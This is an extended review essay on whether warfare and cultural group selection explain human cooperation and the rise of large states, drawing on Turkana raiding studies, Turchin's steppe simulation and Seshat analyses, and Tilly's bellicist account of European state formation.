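This version of the theory does not require altruism, since men may fight just to avoid a fine. Boyd now describes cultural group selection as a process that selects among self-enforcing social arrangements, and he doesn't expect it to make people altruists. The theory is more plausible as a result, but it explains less of the self-sacrifice that Darwin had in mind.

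Even if punishment can stabilise any behaviour in a model, people may not be willing to enforce every behaviour. In *People punish defection, not failures to conform to the majority* (2024), Philippsen, Mieth and colleagues had participants play a game in which each partner could cooperate or defect by taking advantage of the other. Some participants met mostly cooperators and others mostly defectors. Participants punished cooperators among defectors much less than defectors among cooperators, so they weren't simply punishing whoever departed from the local custom. Brief games with strangers can't reproduce a lifetime under a harsh custom, but the result suggests that people start with a bias towards enforcing cooperation.

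### How quickly did New Guinea's groups disappear?

War can select among norms only if it eliminates groups fairly often. Soltis, Boyd and Richerson (1995), in *Can Group-Functional Behaviors Evolve by Cultural Group Selection?*, looked for extinction rates in ethnographies of New Guinea, where many small societies were still fighting one another when anthropologists arrived. In the five areas with usable records, the share of groups that disappeared per 25-year generation ranged from under 10% in the calmest area to possibly as high as 31% in the most violent.

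Most people on the losing side survived. Typically, years of fighting weakened a group until it suffered a sharp defeat. Its members then gave up their land and took refuge with friends and relatives elsewhere. A group could therefore cease to exist while most of its people, and their genes, lived on in other groups. If the refugees adopted their hosts' customs, their old norms disappeared with the group.

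Soltis and colleagues estimated that a beneficial norm would take about 500 to 1,000 years to spread through a region in this way. Simple arithmetic gives a similar answer. Suppose one group in a hundred has the norm, and 10% of groups disappear in each generation, all of them groups that lack it. If the surviving groups divide to fill the gaps, the share with the norm grows by a ninth per generation. The norm reaches 90% of groups in about 43 generations, or nearly 1,100 years. If 20% of groups disappear in each generation, it takes about 500 years.

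Even these figures are optimistic, because they assume that a group with the norm never loses. The New Guinea data show that groups disappeared, but not that less cooperative groups were more likely to. They also cover small numbers of groups over a few decades. The refugees went to friends and relatives, so the norms they adopted were not necessarily the victors'. The study shows that war could have spread norms over the thousands of years since farming began, if cooperation strongly affected who won, but that war spreads norms far too slowly to explain customs that change within a lifetime.

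The Nuer of what is now South Sudan are a favourite example because their institutions seem connected to their victories. In the nineteenth century they took a great deal of land from their Dinka neighbours and absorbed many Dinka. Theorists attribute their success largely to a kinship system that could bring together larger fighting forces. The case combines a cooperative institution, victory and absorption, but we can't infer from one well-chosen example how often the three occur together.

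### Turkana raids

The Turkana of Kenya have no central government, yet they organise raids far larger than a group of relatives could manage. War parties average about 300 men, many of them strangers to one another. They carry assault rifles and may travel up to 60 miles to steal cattle, attack a settlement or avenge an earlier raid. In *Punishment sustains large-scale cooperation in prestate warfare*, Mathew and Boyd (2011) studied a sample of 88 recent raids to find out why the men fight instead of leaving the danger to others.

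Some men desert on the way or hang back in battle, and the community punishes them. A coward's age-mates, the men of his generation group, may beat him and fine him, and people may be less willing to help him when he is in need. Mathew collected the data during nine and a half months of fieldwork between 2008 and 2010, and recruited nomadic herders when they visited a town because the risk of raids made the surrounding settlements too dangerous.

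In one Turkana area, raiding causes about half of all deaths among adult men, whereas violence between individuals causes only about 1%. A society can therefore have little internal violence even when many of its men die fighting outsiders.

Turkana norms forbid raids on other Turkana but encourage raids on other peoples. Mathew and Boyd put the Turkana population at half a million, and Handley and Mathew put it at nearly a million. The ban protects far more people than any one member's kin and acquaintances, as one would expect if selection acted on whole peoples. But members of the protected group do not necessarily benefit equally. Among the neighbouring Karimojong of Uganda, armed raiding increased the people's total herds but made access to cattle more unequal, and it left women and young children less able to cope with bad seasons.

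The Turkana study is strong evidence that punishment helps sustain cooperation among strangers without a state, even when cooperating is dangerous. It gives only indirect evidence about how the norms arose. To show that group selection produced them, we would need evidence that peoples with weaker norms lost ground to the Turkana because their norms were weaker.

The Turkana may also be unusual. According to *When cooperation begets cooperation* (2015), small-scale raids are mostly voluntary, men can drop out beforehand, and a few enthusiasts often do much of the killing. Of 137 Yanomamö men in Venezuela who had taken part in a killing, 60% had done so only once, while one had helped kill 16 people. Such raids depend less on a general duty to serve than Turkana raids do. This evidence, together with the private rewards that Glowacki and Wrangham found for warriors, suggests that many societies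 can raise a small force without punishing the men who stay behind.

### Does cooperation stop where the culture changes?

If competition between cultural groups shaped norms, people should be more willing to cooperate with strangers from culturally similar groups. Handley and Mathew tested this prediction with 16 short stories in which a character could help or harm a stranger. Depending on the version, the stranger belonged to the character's clan, another clan of the same people, or a different people. Participants judged whether the character's behaviour was right or wrong.

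Participants approved of cooperation less often as cultural distance grew. Raising FST from 0.05 to 0.15 nearly halved the predicted chance that a participant would approve of cooperating. Differences in raiding norms predicted the answers best, which Handley and Mathew take as a sign that warfare put those norms under especially strong selection. Some concern for outsiders remained. Approval was highest, and fell least with cultural distance, for sharing relief food with a hungry woman and helping an injured man to hospital. Few people approved of trusting a stranger to sell a cow and bring back the money.

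Geographical distance had no clear effect of its own, which counts against the idea that people are kinder to neighbours because they might meet again. But distance and cultural difference were very closely correlated (0.93), so the data can do little to separate their effects. Much of the comparison is also between people's own group and groups they have exchanged raids with. They might refuse to help a Toposa or a Samburu because of those raids, regardless of either culture's past success or failure.

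The Rendille are an exception that suggests norms can also follow political calculation. This small and militarily weak people more often approved of helping Samburu strangers than of helping Rendille from another clan, even though they were culturally closer to the other Rendille. They depend on good relations with the stronger Samburu, and Handley and Mathew accept that discussion among elders may have produced this norm. Cooperation extended across an ethnic boundary in this case because peace was useful, without any conquest.

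### Could people have invented these norms for themselves?

Smith does not dispute that larger and better-organised societies have often displaced others. But he doubts that groups acquired their norms by chance and competition then selected the good ones, because people often redesign their norms when they see them failing. In the 1970s, for example, fishermen in the Turkish village of Alanya were overfishing their waters. After about ten years of experiments, they settled on a system of fishing rights that benefited everyone and made cheating easy to detect. They did not copy it from a more successful village, and no rival threatened to replace them.

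Institutions can also be designed to deal with the second-order free-rider problem. Many communities that share fisheries, forests or irrigation systems let those who catch cheats keep the fines, which gives them a reason to enforce the rules. People can also choose their partners. Herders may refuse to combine their animals with those of a man known for cowardice or theft, and they can avoid him for their own protection, without making any sacrifice for the group. Krasnow, Delton and colleagues (2015), in *Group Cooperation without Group Selection*, argue that even modest punishment can produce a great deal of cooperation without selection between groups.

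These explanations work best where individuals can see some benefit to themselves. Boyd and Richerson argue that self-interest is not enough in large groups. In their example of 300 men in battle, one man who punishes a coward makes victory only slightly more likely, and he shares that small gain with everyone else. Smith accepts this objection to simple self-interest and relies on institutions that reward the punisher. The Turkana evidence fits either view, since a community could have adopted its fines because they worked or inherited them from ancestors whose rivals lacked them.

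The willingness to punish on behalf of others also varies too much between societies to be a universal foundation for cooperation. *More 'altruistic' punishment in larger societies* reports experiments in which people from large, complex societies were more likely than people from small ones to punish someone for cheating a third party. *Norm violations and punishments across human societies* (2023) contrasts the Enga of New Guinea, whose customary courts often involve third parties, with the Mentawai of Indonesia. A study of 444 offences among the Mentawai found that third parties mediated disputes but found no evidence that they punished offenders. The theory holds that third-party punishment made large societies possible, but large societies may have produced some of that punishment.

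Smith also points to a survey in which 60 cultures regarded much the same things as moral, including bravery, returning favours and helping kin and the group. He argues that if punishment can sustain any norm and groups acquire norms by chance, norms should vary more than this. He allows that competition may have already removed the societies with the worst norms, which would also explain the similarity. Since both accounts predict that useful norms will be common, distinguishing them requires following norms over time to see whether they began as solutions to a problem or spread only after the societies that held them won.

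In *A model for warfare in stratified small-scale societies* (2017), Pandit, Pradhan and van Schaik assume that men join a war only when it benefits them, and that victors and losers eventually merge into one group, which divides its resources as equally or unequally as the winners did. Other things being equal, egalitarian groups tend to beat despotic ones, even when the despotic groups are stronger. In this model, war can spread a more equal social order even though warriors fight for their own benefit and the losers are not wiped out.

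### War, imitation and migration

A successful group's norms can spread through conquest, imitation or migration, or because the group grows faster and founds new communities. Richerson and colleagues don't estimate how much each route contributed, and they acknowledge that they can't yet say precisely how important cultural group selection was compared with other causes of cooperation. In a commentary on their paper, Turchin and Thomas Currie called the theory plausible but wanted it tested against real-world data.

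Cooperative norms can spread much faster by imitation than by war. In California, water users who had been draining a shared groundwater basin agreed on rules to limit pumping, and surrounding districts borrowed and adapted them. Competition can also raise cooperation without violence. Handley and Mathew consider a study of business firms the most direct earlier support for the theory. It found that stronger competition between firms increased cooperation inside them.

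War probably most influenced norms about war itself, such as the duty to fight, the punishment of deserters and the ban on raiding one's own people. These norms affect who wins, and a threatened society has good reason to copy them from a victorious neighbour. Norms about sharing food, managing water or keeping promises in trade are at least as likely to have spread by the other routes, and people have reasons to adopt them even if they never face an enemy.

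A defeated society will not necessarily adopt the norms that made the winners strong. Santana, Patel and colleagues (2016) pointed out in a commentary that less successful groups usually adopt only some of a successful group's traits, as when religions blend old and new beliefs. A defeated people might accept the victors' gods and weapons but keep its own rules about whom to trust.

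## Does war explain where large societies arose?

The Turkana sustain cooperation among hundreds of thousands of people who share a language and a way of life, but an empire needs cooperation among millions who may share neither. In *War, space, and the evolution of Old World complex societies*, Turchin, Currie and colleagues (2013) argue that war made cooperation possible at this scale too. They built a simulation based on the argument and compared its output with maps of real empires.

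Their account concerns what Turchin calls ultrasocial traits, the burdensome norms and institutions that hold very large societies together. These include a willingness to trust and help people from other ethnic groups, government by professional officials, schooling of the kind that trained China's mandarins, and religions that could unite many peoples, such as Buddhism in India's Maurya Empire.

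These traits benefit the whole society but burden the groups and regions within it. An ethnic group that trusts everyone is easily exploited by one that keeps its favours for its own members, as an ethnic mafia does. When an empire breaks up, its former provinces may gradually lose their bureaucracies and schools, as parts of western Europe did after Rome fell. Turchin and colleagues conclude that only competition between societies preserves such traits. They acknowledge that societies compete in many ways, but they model only war.

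They argue that from about 1500 BCE to 1500 CE, war was most intense near the Eurasian steppe, the belt of grassland where horse-riding nomads lived. The nomads destroyed weaker farming states. Chariots, mounted archery and heavy cavalry also spread outward from the edge of the steppe as farming states adopted them. If war selects for ultrasocial traits, large states should appear first near the steppe and later farther away.

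### How the simulation works

The simulation divides Africa, Europe and Asia into squares of 100 by 100 kilometres. Every square with agriculture starts as an independent state. Each ultrasocial trait is either present or absent in the state's community.

Communities gain traits rarely and lose them easily. If μ01 is the chance of gaining a missing trait and μ10 the chance of losing one, then without war the share of traits present settles at

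u = μ01/(μ01 + μ10)

For instance, if a community had a 1 in 10,000 chance of gaining each missing trait at each step and a 1 in 500 chance of losing each trait it had, it would have about 5% of the traits at any time.

Squares on a border attack in a random direction, and coastal squares can also attack by sea. The outcome depends on each state's power:

power = 1 + β × U × S

S is the number of squares in the state, U is the average number of ultrasocial traits per square, and β is a constant. Mountains add to the defender's power. The probability that an attack succeeds is the attacker's power minus the defender's, divided by the sum of the two, or zero if the attacker is weaker. Suppose β is 1, and a state of ten squares with two traits each attacks a state of five squares with one trait each. Their powers are 21 and 6, so the attack succeeds 56% of the time.

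Because U is an average, U × S is the total number of ultrasocial traits across the state's squares. A state of 50 squares with no such traits has a power of 1, the same as a single square with none. Size helps only if the state has some of these traits, so their advantage in war is an assumption built into the model.

A victorious state annexes the square it attacked, and the defeated community may then copy all of the attacking square's traits and lose any that the attacking square lacks. Ultrasocial traits spread because states with more of them win more often, not because the copying itself directly favours cooperation.

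Military technology affects only this copying step, not a state's chance of winning. It makes a conquered square more likely to take on the conqueror's traits, because better offensive weapons are supposed to make victories more decisive. The squares along the steppe start with all the military technologies, which then spread from neighbour to neighbour. Mountains make copying less likely.

Finally, any state can break up into its separate squares. The risk rises with the state's size and falls with the average number of ultrasocial traits per square, so a large state needs many of these traits to last.

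### What happens to the defeated

Turchin and colleagues call the copying step "ethnocide". They say it may stand for religious conversion, a change of language, the replacement of a defeated people's educated elite, expulsion or genocide. The model does not distinguish between these, because the square ends up with the same traits whether its people learned new customs or other people replaced them.

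In a 2010 paper on what happened to the inhabitants of conquered cities, Turchin found that genocide was about ten times as frequent in wars on steppe frontiers as in wars between culturally similar groups. Killing was therefore probably a substantial part of what the model's copying step represents near the steppe, where copying is most likely. The simulation can explain how cooperation spread across a map without implying that the victors cooperated with the people they conquered.

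### Comparing the simulation with history

Turchin and colleagues used historical atlases to map every state larger than about 100,000 square kilometres at 100-year intervals. For each of three 1,000-year eras, they calculated how often each of 2,647 agricultural squares lay inside such a state, which gave 7,941 data points. They compared these with the average of 20 simulation runs.

In both the simulation and the data, large states appear first in Mesopotamia, Egypt and northern China. In the simulation they spread next to the Mediterranean, northern India and southern China, and later to northern Europe, Japan, South-East Asia and sub-Saharan Africa. The match is much worse without some parts of the model:

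| Version of the model | 1500–500 BCE | 500 BCE–500 CE | 500–1500 CE | Overall R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| Mountains have no effect | 0.31 | 0.46 | 0.35 | 0.48 |
| Military technology has no effect | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.16 |
| Military technology starts in random places | 0.03 | 0.11 | 0.00 | 0.17 |

Overall, the simulation's predictions account for 65% of the variation in the historical data (R² = 0.65). That is high for a model with 12 parameters, only four of which have much effect on the result.

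War did not necessarily cause 65% of the growth of large states, because anything else that spread outward from the steppe on a similar timetable would account for much of the same 65%. Turchin was therefore mistaken when he wrote, in a question-and-answer post about the paper, that factors missing from the model could provide at best the remaining 35% of the explanation.

In the version that scored 16%, states still fight and conquer each other, but conquest is equally likely to replace the defeated community's traits everywhere, apart from the effect of mountains. The fall from 65% to 16% shows that the model's score depends on a difference between regions near the steppe and regions far from it. It doesn't show that large states would have failed to arise without war.

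Turchin also argued that four adjustable parameters cannot overfit 7,941 data points, but the points are far from independent, because a single empire of 3 million square kilometres covers about 300 squares. His better defence is that the model already explained more than half the variance with his first guesses for the parameters. A reader of his post asked whether the model's fit came mainly from the large areas without empires, which are easy to predict. Turchin replied that latitude would predict little, but that does not measure how well the model predicts differences among regions that had empires.

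Madge, Colavizza and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing Simulations of Imperial Dynamics and Conflict in the Ancient World*, rebuilt the model independently and got a similar fit. They then tested it on things it had not been designed to match. It predicted where cities were large fairly well, but its individual states did not resemble real ones. In runs for 100 and 300 CE, the area of the Roman Empire usually contained many tiny states and few large ones. The model predicted the locations of historical battles poorly across the Old World, and only somewhat better in Europe, the Middle East and North Africa. The list of battles came from Wikipedia and probably covers Western history best.

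Their most damaging result came when they made states prefer to attack weaker neighbours instead of choosing at random. R² fell to between 0.22 and 0.39 depending on the era, and large states spread almost everywhere. It then made little difference whether military technology started on the steppe or in random places. The model probably leaves out whatever kept strong states from conquering all their weak neighbours, such as the difficulty of supplying an army far from home, though the better fit of random attacks could also mean that rulers often fought whoever was nearby. Either way, the steppe's importance in the simulation depends on states choosing targets at random, which Madge and colleagues consider unrealistic.

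### Testing war against its rivals

A simulation of one theory cannot show that other theories would do worse. Turchin, Whitehouse and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangling the evolutionary drivers of social complexity*, compared many theories using Seshat, a database that records information about past societies in a standard form. The sample covered 373 societies from 35 regions, from 9600 BCE to 1900 CE. To avoid studying only the successes, the database's designers had picked some places where complex societies arose early, some where they arose late and some in between, in each of ten parts of the world.

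They tried to explain three outcomes:

- Social scale combines a state's population, its territory and the size of its largest settlement.
- Hierarchy is the average number of levels in its army, its administration and its settlements.
- Governance counts 11 features, such as full-time officials, examinations, judges and a legal code.

The 17 possible causes came from the main theories of how states arose. They included crop yields, irrigation, markets, money, writing, class divisions, human sacrifice and belief in gods who punish wrongdoing. The two related to war were the variety and sophistication of a society's weapons and armour, and the spread of iron and cavalry. The study used each society's characteristics in one century to predict its scale, hierarchy and governance in the next, and tried more than 100,000 combinations of causes.

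Iron and cavalry had the strongest effect on all three outcomes. More sophisticated weaponry predicted more hierarchy and governance, but its additional effect on scale was not statistically significant. Productive farming predicted all three, and a long history of farming clearly predicted scale and hierarchy. None of the other theories had consistent support. Models that combined farming with public works, trade or information systems fitted the data far worse than models that combined farming with war.

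The study gives an equation for scale, which shows how large the effect is:

next scale = −0.24 + 1.2 × scale − 0.04 × scale² + 0.10 × yield + 0.00002 × years of farming + 0.16 × iron and cavalry

Yield is in tonnes per hectare, and the last variable is 0 before iron and cavalry arrive and 2 once both are present. A scale of 3 corresponds to a population of about 1,000, and 6 to about a million. In a region that produces one tonne per hectare and has farmed for 3,000 years, the predicted scale levels off at about 4.6, or some 36,000 people, without iron and cavalry, and at 6.0 with both. These figures are approximate because the published coefficients are rounded, but the gap is roughly that between a large chiefdom and a kingdom.

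The models explain about 90% of the variation in each outcome, mainly because most societies resemble what they were a century earlier. Without the terms for a society's own past, they explain 58–71%. The finding is also partly circular, because hierarchy includes military ranks and governance includes professional officers and soldiers. Part of the finding is therefore that societies with more advanced weapons later had more elaborate armies. Scale doesn't have this problem, and iron and cavalry predict it strongly.

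Large states might have caused military progress, instead of the other way round. According to the study, however, stateless people on the steppe invented mounted warfare, which then spread to the states. *Rise of the war machines*, an earlier analysis of the same database, found that the size and governance of individual states were weak predictors of advances in military technology, and that world population, connections between regions, iron-working and horse riding were much better ones. This finding is good evidence against the simplest form of reverse causation.

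Turchin's book *The Great Holocene Transformation*, published in September 2025, is largely a synthesis of this work. The Holocene is the roughly 10,000 years since the last ice age. Scheidel (2026), a historian of the premodern world, reports in the review essay *Toward a New Universal History?* that the book covers 536 states and other independent societies. A single measure of complexity captures 79% of the variation among them. The book is more explicit than the earlier studies about the harm that competition did. According to a summary by the Complexity Science Hub, the Vienna institute where Turchin works, competition between societies led to oppression and inequality as well as to institutions that improved people's welfare.

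### What else could the steppe stand for?

Distance from the steppe is not a measure of war, and horses and iron did more than make war deadlier. Horses carry messages and supplies, so a ruler who has them can govern more territory even if his subjects are no more cooperative. Iron tools also raised harvests, as Turchin and colleagues acknowledge. Regions near the main routes across Eurasia tended to receive new weapons early, but they would have received other useful ideas early too.

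The later studies rule out some of these alternatives. Thomas Currie, Turchin and others reported in 2020 that large societies were more common both where farming was older and where the steppe was closer, so the age of farming does not account for the link between the steppe and large societies. They found no support for the claim that naturally fertile regions had more large societies. In the 2022 test, markets and money did not explain the growth of states either, although the test recorded whether a society had markets, which is a poor measure of how much it traded.

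Transport is harder to rule out as an explanation. The Aztecs had good weapons and a capital of at least 150,000 people, but controlled less than 30,000 square kilometres. Turchin and colleagues attribute this mainly to the need to move troops and supplies on foot. They add that the Incas, who built the only very large empire in the Americas before Europeans arrived, had llamas to carry loads. Scheidel replies that llamas do little to explain such a large and diverse empire. But if pack animals do matter that much, horses may have enlarged Eurasian empires in the same way, without any selection for cooperation.

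The Hawaiian case raises a similar doubt. Several chiefdoms had long competed for control of Hawaii, and Kamehameha I united the islands soon after Western weapons became available. Turchin and colleagues cite this as an example of military technology creating a larger society. But it happened within Kamehameha's lifetime, too quickly for selection among many societies to have had much effect, and a new weapon can let one side conquer the rest without such selection.

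### Can historians agree on the data?

Databases of past societies rely on judgments, such as whether a society that vanished 3,000 years ago had full-time officials. *Coding culture*, a set of recommendations for such databases, warns that a research assistant's single answer can hide serious disagreement among experts. Historians also object that a few variables cannot capture what made each society distinctive.

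*Cliodynamics in indexed scientific literature (2003–2026)* (Díaz-Téllez and Mejía-Ríos, 2026) describes a serious error in a study that used Seshat. In 2019, several of the database's creators reported that complex societies came before gods who punish wrongdoing. Most of the relevant data points were missing, and the study treated the gaps as evidence that such gods were absent. When critics used only the observed data, or filled the gaps with standard methods, the result reversed. *Nature* retracted the paper in 2021.

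The 2022 study of war used those standard methods, filling gaps with a range of plausible values and allowing for disagreement among experts. Its main evidence is also easier to record, because swords and armour survive in the ground much better than traces of beliefs about gods. The larger problem is a lack of independent work. Turchin was an author of more than a third of the 127 publications that Díaz-Téllez and Mejía-Ríos found in cliodynamics, the field that models history mathematically. Scheidel notes that few historians have engaged with the results, although they are best placed to find errors.

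### Is a large society a cooperative one?

In their 2013 comparison, Turchin and colleagues used only data on territory, not on whether people in large empires trusted strangers or whether officials were honest. Their simulation includes ultrasocial traits, but no historical data show that these traits were most common where the simulation predicts. The 2022 study comes closer to testing this because it covers officials, courts and examinations, which are institutions of the kind the theory describes. However, institutions such as tax offices can just as easily serve rulers who rob their subjects.

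Turchin's answer depends partly on how he defines cooperation. In *What is society?*, Turchin (2026) defines it as people's capacity to coordinate towards collective goals despite the temptation to free-ride. He argues that a state survives only if it maintains cooperation, particularly among its elites. This is a reasonable claim about states, since an empire whose governors and generals all pursue their own interests will soon break up, but it requires very little cooperation from the rest of the population.

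*Social complexity promotes cooperation and functional integration in large-scale societies* (Sandeford, Turchin and colleagues, 2026) argues that as population density rises, people meet too many strangers to rely on knowing one another, so they need rules and institutions instead. Its model predicts that a state with ten times the population will have about seven times the territory and one and a half times the social complexity, and data on hundreds of societies fit the prediction. This supports the view that large societies need institutions to function, but it can't show how much of the resulting order came from trust and how much from fear of punishment, or whether conquered peasants got anything in return for their taxes.

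## Did war build cooperative states in Europe?

From about 1500, European governments left tax accounts, treaties and maps that let historians trace how rulers paid for their wars and what their subjects got in return. The most influential reading of these records is bellicist theory, which Charles Tilly summed up in 1975: "War made the state, and the state made war." He developed it in a 1985 essay and his 1990 book *Coercion, Capital, and European States*.

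Tilly gave shared norms a much smaller role than Turchin does. He argued in *War Making and State Making as Organized Crime* (1985) that European rulers looked more like "coercive and self-seeking entrepreneurs" than like agents of a society that had agreed to be governed or already had the norms to support a government.

### The protection racket

Tilly defines a racketeer as someone who creates a threat and then charges for reducing it. This includes a gangster who takes money from shopkeepers in return for not burning down their shops, and a king who provokes his neighbour and then taxes his subjects to keep the neighbour's army out. Someone who shields people from a danger he has little control over is a legitimate protector. Many governments were part racketeer and part protector.

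Tilly divides what rulers did with organised violence into four activities:

- War making removes or neutralises rivals outside the ruler's territory.
- State making does the same to rivals inside it.
- Protection does the same to the enemies of the ruler's clients, such as landlords and merchants.
- Extraction, mainly taxation, supplies the means for the other three.

Fighting wars, subduing rivals at home, collecting taxes and protecting supporters each made the others easier. A lord who won enough wars to dominate a region needed men, food and money to go on fighting. To collect them, he had to disarm or buy off the local magnates who could refuse. The Tudors broke up the private armies of the great English lords, and Louis XIII of France began destroying his lords' castles in the 1620s. Collecting taxes also required permanent offices, courts and accounts, which made the next war easier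 to pay for. Bankers lent money in return for protection against their own rivals. Tilly stresses that nobody planned the national states that emerged as a by-product of rulers' efforts to win wars.

Some subjects profited from the racket. In an example Tilly borrows from the economic historian Frederic Lane, a prince collects 75 in taxes, spends 50 on holding off enemies and keeping order, and keeps the other 25 as tribute. One of his merchants pays 10 of those taxes, while foreign competitors pay their own princes 15 for the same access to world markets. The merchant is 5 better off than his competitors, so he has good reason to support the prince even though the prince overcharges everyone.

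According to Tilly, rulers also conceded guarantees of rights, representative assemblies and courts of appeal when ordinary people resisted vigorously. Resistance achieved most when part of the ruling class joined in, as the English gentry did against Charles I. Tilly contrasts these European states with many that became independent in the twentieth century and received their weapons from foreign patrons. Their armies did not need to bargain with taxpayers and often came to dominate every other organisation in the country. If he is right, dependence on their own subjects restrained European rulers, and war mattered because it increased that dependence.

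The 1990 book describes several paths to the national state, which governs people directly instead of through local lords. Rulers in Prussia and Russia relied mostly on coercion, while rich trading cities could survive for a long time by buying what they needed. National states eventually replaced both kinds of state.

### Elimination and reform

This theory involves two mechanisms. The first is selection, in which states that could not keep up lost territory or disappeared. Tilly wrote that before the twentieth century any state that failed to put considerable effort into war was likely to disappear, and that fewer states generally came out of each large war than had gone in. The second is design, in which rulers who survived reformed their governments to prepare for the next war. Prussia, with few people and powerful neighbours, built an enormous bureaucracy to support an army that could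 match theirs. Peter the Great rebuilt Russia on Dutch models.

War selects among institutions only if the winner's institutions replace the loser's, and in Europe they often didn't. Before the French Revolution, almost every large state was a composite of provinces that kept much of their autonomy after a king conquered or inherited them, so a dynasty could double its territory without spreading its way of governing.

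### How many states disappeared?

The fall in the number of European states is the usual evidence for selection, but its size depends on what counts as a state. *War Did Make States* (Cederman, Galano Toro and colleagues, 2023) cites Tilly's estimate of 200 states in 1500 and as few as 25 in 1918. In the standard account as described by the political scientist Anna Grzymała-Busse, quoted in Duck of Minerva's *Recentering the Catholic Church in European State Transformation* (2021), the number fell from up to 500 in 1500 to 30 four centuries later. The figure of 500 includes what Tilly called "would-be states, statelets, and state-like organizations".

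*The Economic Origins of the Territorial State* (Abramson 2016) maps every European state from 1100 to 1790. It counts a territory as a state if it was free of foreign occupation, could tax and was under a single executive. By this definition, Europe had 263 states in 1490 and 215 in 1790, a fall of only 18% over three centuries of almost constant war.

The typical state also became smaller. The median fell from about 15,000 square kilometres in 1100 to about 290 in 1790, although a few very large states pulled the average up. Large states were more likely to disappear than small ones. Among states that had lasted a century, one at the 75th percentile of size was about a third less likely to survive the next period than one at the 25th. This relationship did not change when cannon, new fortifications and standing armies made war more expensive, which is when bellicist theory expects small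 states to fail.

Abramson explains this by the growth of towns. Before mass conscription, states could hire soldiers, and trading cities could afford them. Venice's fifteenth-century revenue was 60% greater than France's. Small states multiplied in the urban belt from the Low Countries through the Rhineland to northern Italy, and large ones formed where there were few towns.

Political fragmentation might have caused towns to grow, rather than the reverse. Abramson tested this using slow changes in how well the local temperature suited wheat, which affected how many townspeople an area could feed. The number of states also rose where these changes made towns grow. The method works only if the climate affected the number of states through towns alone. That is debatable, since a better harvest also gives a lord more to tax, but the result remained when he controlled for estimated income per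 head.

Voluntary cooperation kept small states alive for centuries, but the cities' alliances struggled to make members contribute and to command their armies. The Hanseatic League, an association of trading towns, could do little more than expel members that refused to pay, and it could not make all its members join its war against Denmark in 1360. At Döffingen in 1388, the army of another league of towns needed the consent of some forty commissioners to manoeuvre, and it lost to a smaller force.

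### Did war move the borders?

Abramson compared the sizes of states but did not check which of them gained land by fighting. Cederman and colleagues checked this by matching his maps of states at five-year intervals with a list of 346 wars between states from 1490 to 1790. They counted a gain as war-related only if the two states had fought on opposite sides and the land changed hands during or immediately after the war.

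Concentration here means the probability that two randomly chosen places in Europe belong to the same state. It rose from 0.09 in 1490 to 0.23 in 1790. It could rise this much even if the number of states barely changed. If ten states each hold a tenth of a continent, the probability is 0.10. If one of them grows to 46% and the other nine shrink to 6% each, the probability rises to 0.24.

States gained far more land in wartime than in peacetime, especially from smaller opponents, and those that had already gained land through war tended to gain more. Prussia grew mainly by war, while France gained slightly more land peacefully than by war. The Habsburgs acquired much of their early empire through marriage and later took a great deal of land from the Ottomans by force. Most war-related gains appear in peace treaties, so they are unlikely to have merely coincided with the wars.

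Cederman and colleagues also found that large states were more likely to disappear overall, but that in wartime small states disappeared far more often than large ones. The reverse was true in peacetime, when dynastic unions could merge kingdoms. They say their results support war-driven expansion but not a "Darwinian" process in which conquest eliminates weak states.

The two studies disagree less than their titles suggest. Abramson gives Nassau and Russia equal weight, which suits a test of whether war made small states unviable, and before 1790 it did not. Cederman and colleagues weight states by territory, which is better for measuring how much of Europe came under a few powerful rulers. A post on the political science blog Duck of Minerva defends Tilly on the grounds that larger states did absorb the small German ones in the later nineteenth century. That is true, but Tilly's theory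 makes only a weak prediction if it allows unfit states to survive for three hundred years.

### Why war ruined some states

Spain and Poland also fought many wars, but their governments did not grow strong like Britain's. In *State Capacity and Military Conflict* (2012), the economists Gennaioli and Voth attribute the difference to how much money mattered in war and how divided each country was to begin with.

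A simplified version of their model shows why war can discourage reform. Two rulers each collect 10 a year, and one could raise this to 14 by taking tax collection away from local lords, at a cost of 3 in bribes and suppressed revolts. In peacetime the reform is worthwhile. But if war is certain, the winner takes both revenues, and money has no effect on who wins, the reformer has only a 50% chance of keeping the extra 4. The reform is then worth 2 to him, less than it costs, so he leaves the lords alone. If the extra money instead raises his chance of victory to 70%, his expected revenue rises from 10 to 16.8, a gain of 6.8, and the reform is worthwhile again. In a divided country where the same reform costs 8, it isn't worthwhile in any of these cases, so the ruler gives up competing and his neighbours eventually take his land. If money becomes even more decisive in war, reform can be worthwhile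 there too.

This would explain why centuries of medieval warfare produced so few strong states. A sample of battles gives the model some support. Before 1650, the side with more tax revenue won only 14 of 57 battles. From 1650 to 1800, it won 185 of 313, or 59%. However, more than two fifths of the later battles come from the last 25 years, so a single generation of wars strongly influences that figure.

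Internal divisions mattered, as the model predicts. Gennaioli and Voth counted how many states had existed in 1300 on the territory of each later country. Countries formed from more of these states collected much less tax per head, though the gap was wide only after 1650. Spain taxed Castile heavily but got little from its other kingdoms. When the Count-Duke of Olivares tried to make them contribute during the Thirty Years' War, Catalonia, Portugal and Naples rebelled. Gennaioli and Voth acknowledge that their results are correlations among a small number of countries. But the results point to a difficulty for any theory in which conquest builds capable states, because each new province could bring in another set of nobles with privileges to defend.

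### Institutions from the Church

The institutions that war made useful to rulers already existed. *New Perspectives on State Formation* (Dincecco, 2023) reviews several books that trace them to the Middle Ages. In *Sacred Foundations*, Grzymała-Busse argues that kings copied their tax collection, courts and petition procedures from the Catholic Church, which also developed ideas of consent and representation and the practice of deciding by majority. Popes kept Europe divided so that no emperor could threaten them. Jørgen Møller and Jonathan Doucette argue that the Church supported parliaments and self-governing towns to limit the power of kings. Grzymała-Busse sees the wars of early modern Europe as a consequence of medieval state building, not its cause.

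Møller and two other colleagues offer a peaceful explanation for larger kingdoms as well. When the eldest son inherited everything, a king's death no longer broke up his lands, and if there was no son, a daughter's marriage could join two realms.

Dincecco replies that war already mattered in the Middle Ages. He cites a study he co-wrote, which found that medieval states under greater military pressure were more likely to establish parliaments. Another study, of more than 2,300 German towns, linked conflict to both representative government and the ability to tax. Both sides may be right, because the Church could provide the model for a parliament while an expensive war gave the king a reason to call one. Popes also fought some of their rivals through proxies, so the Church's influence was not entirely peaceful.

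### Victory and defeat in Latin America

In the 1860s Paraguay had a more capable government than Argentina and mobilised more of its people for war. It fought Argentina, Brazil and Uruguay from 1864 to 1870 and lost catastrophically. Over the following decades its government became weak while Argentina's became strong. Schenoni argues in *Bringing War Back In* that neither selection nor preparation for war explains this, because the more capable state lost but survived, and most of the divergence came long after the fighting.

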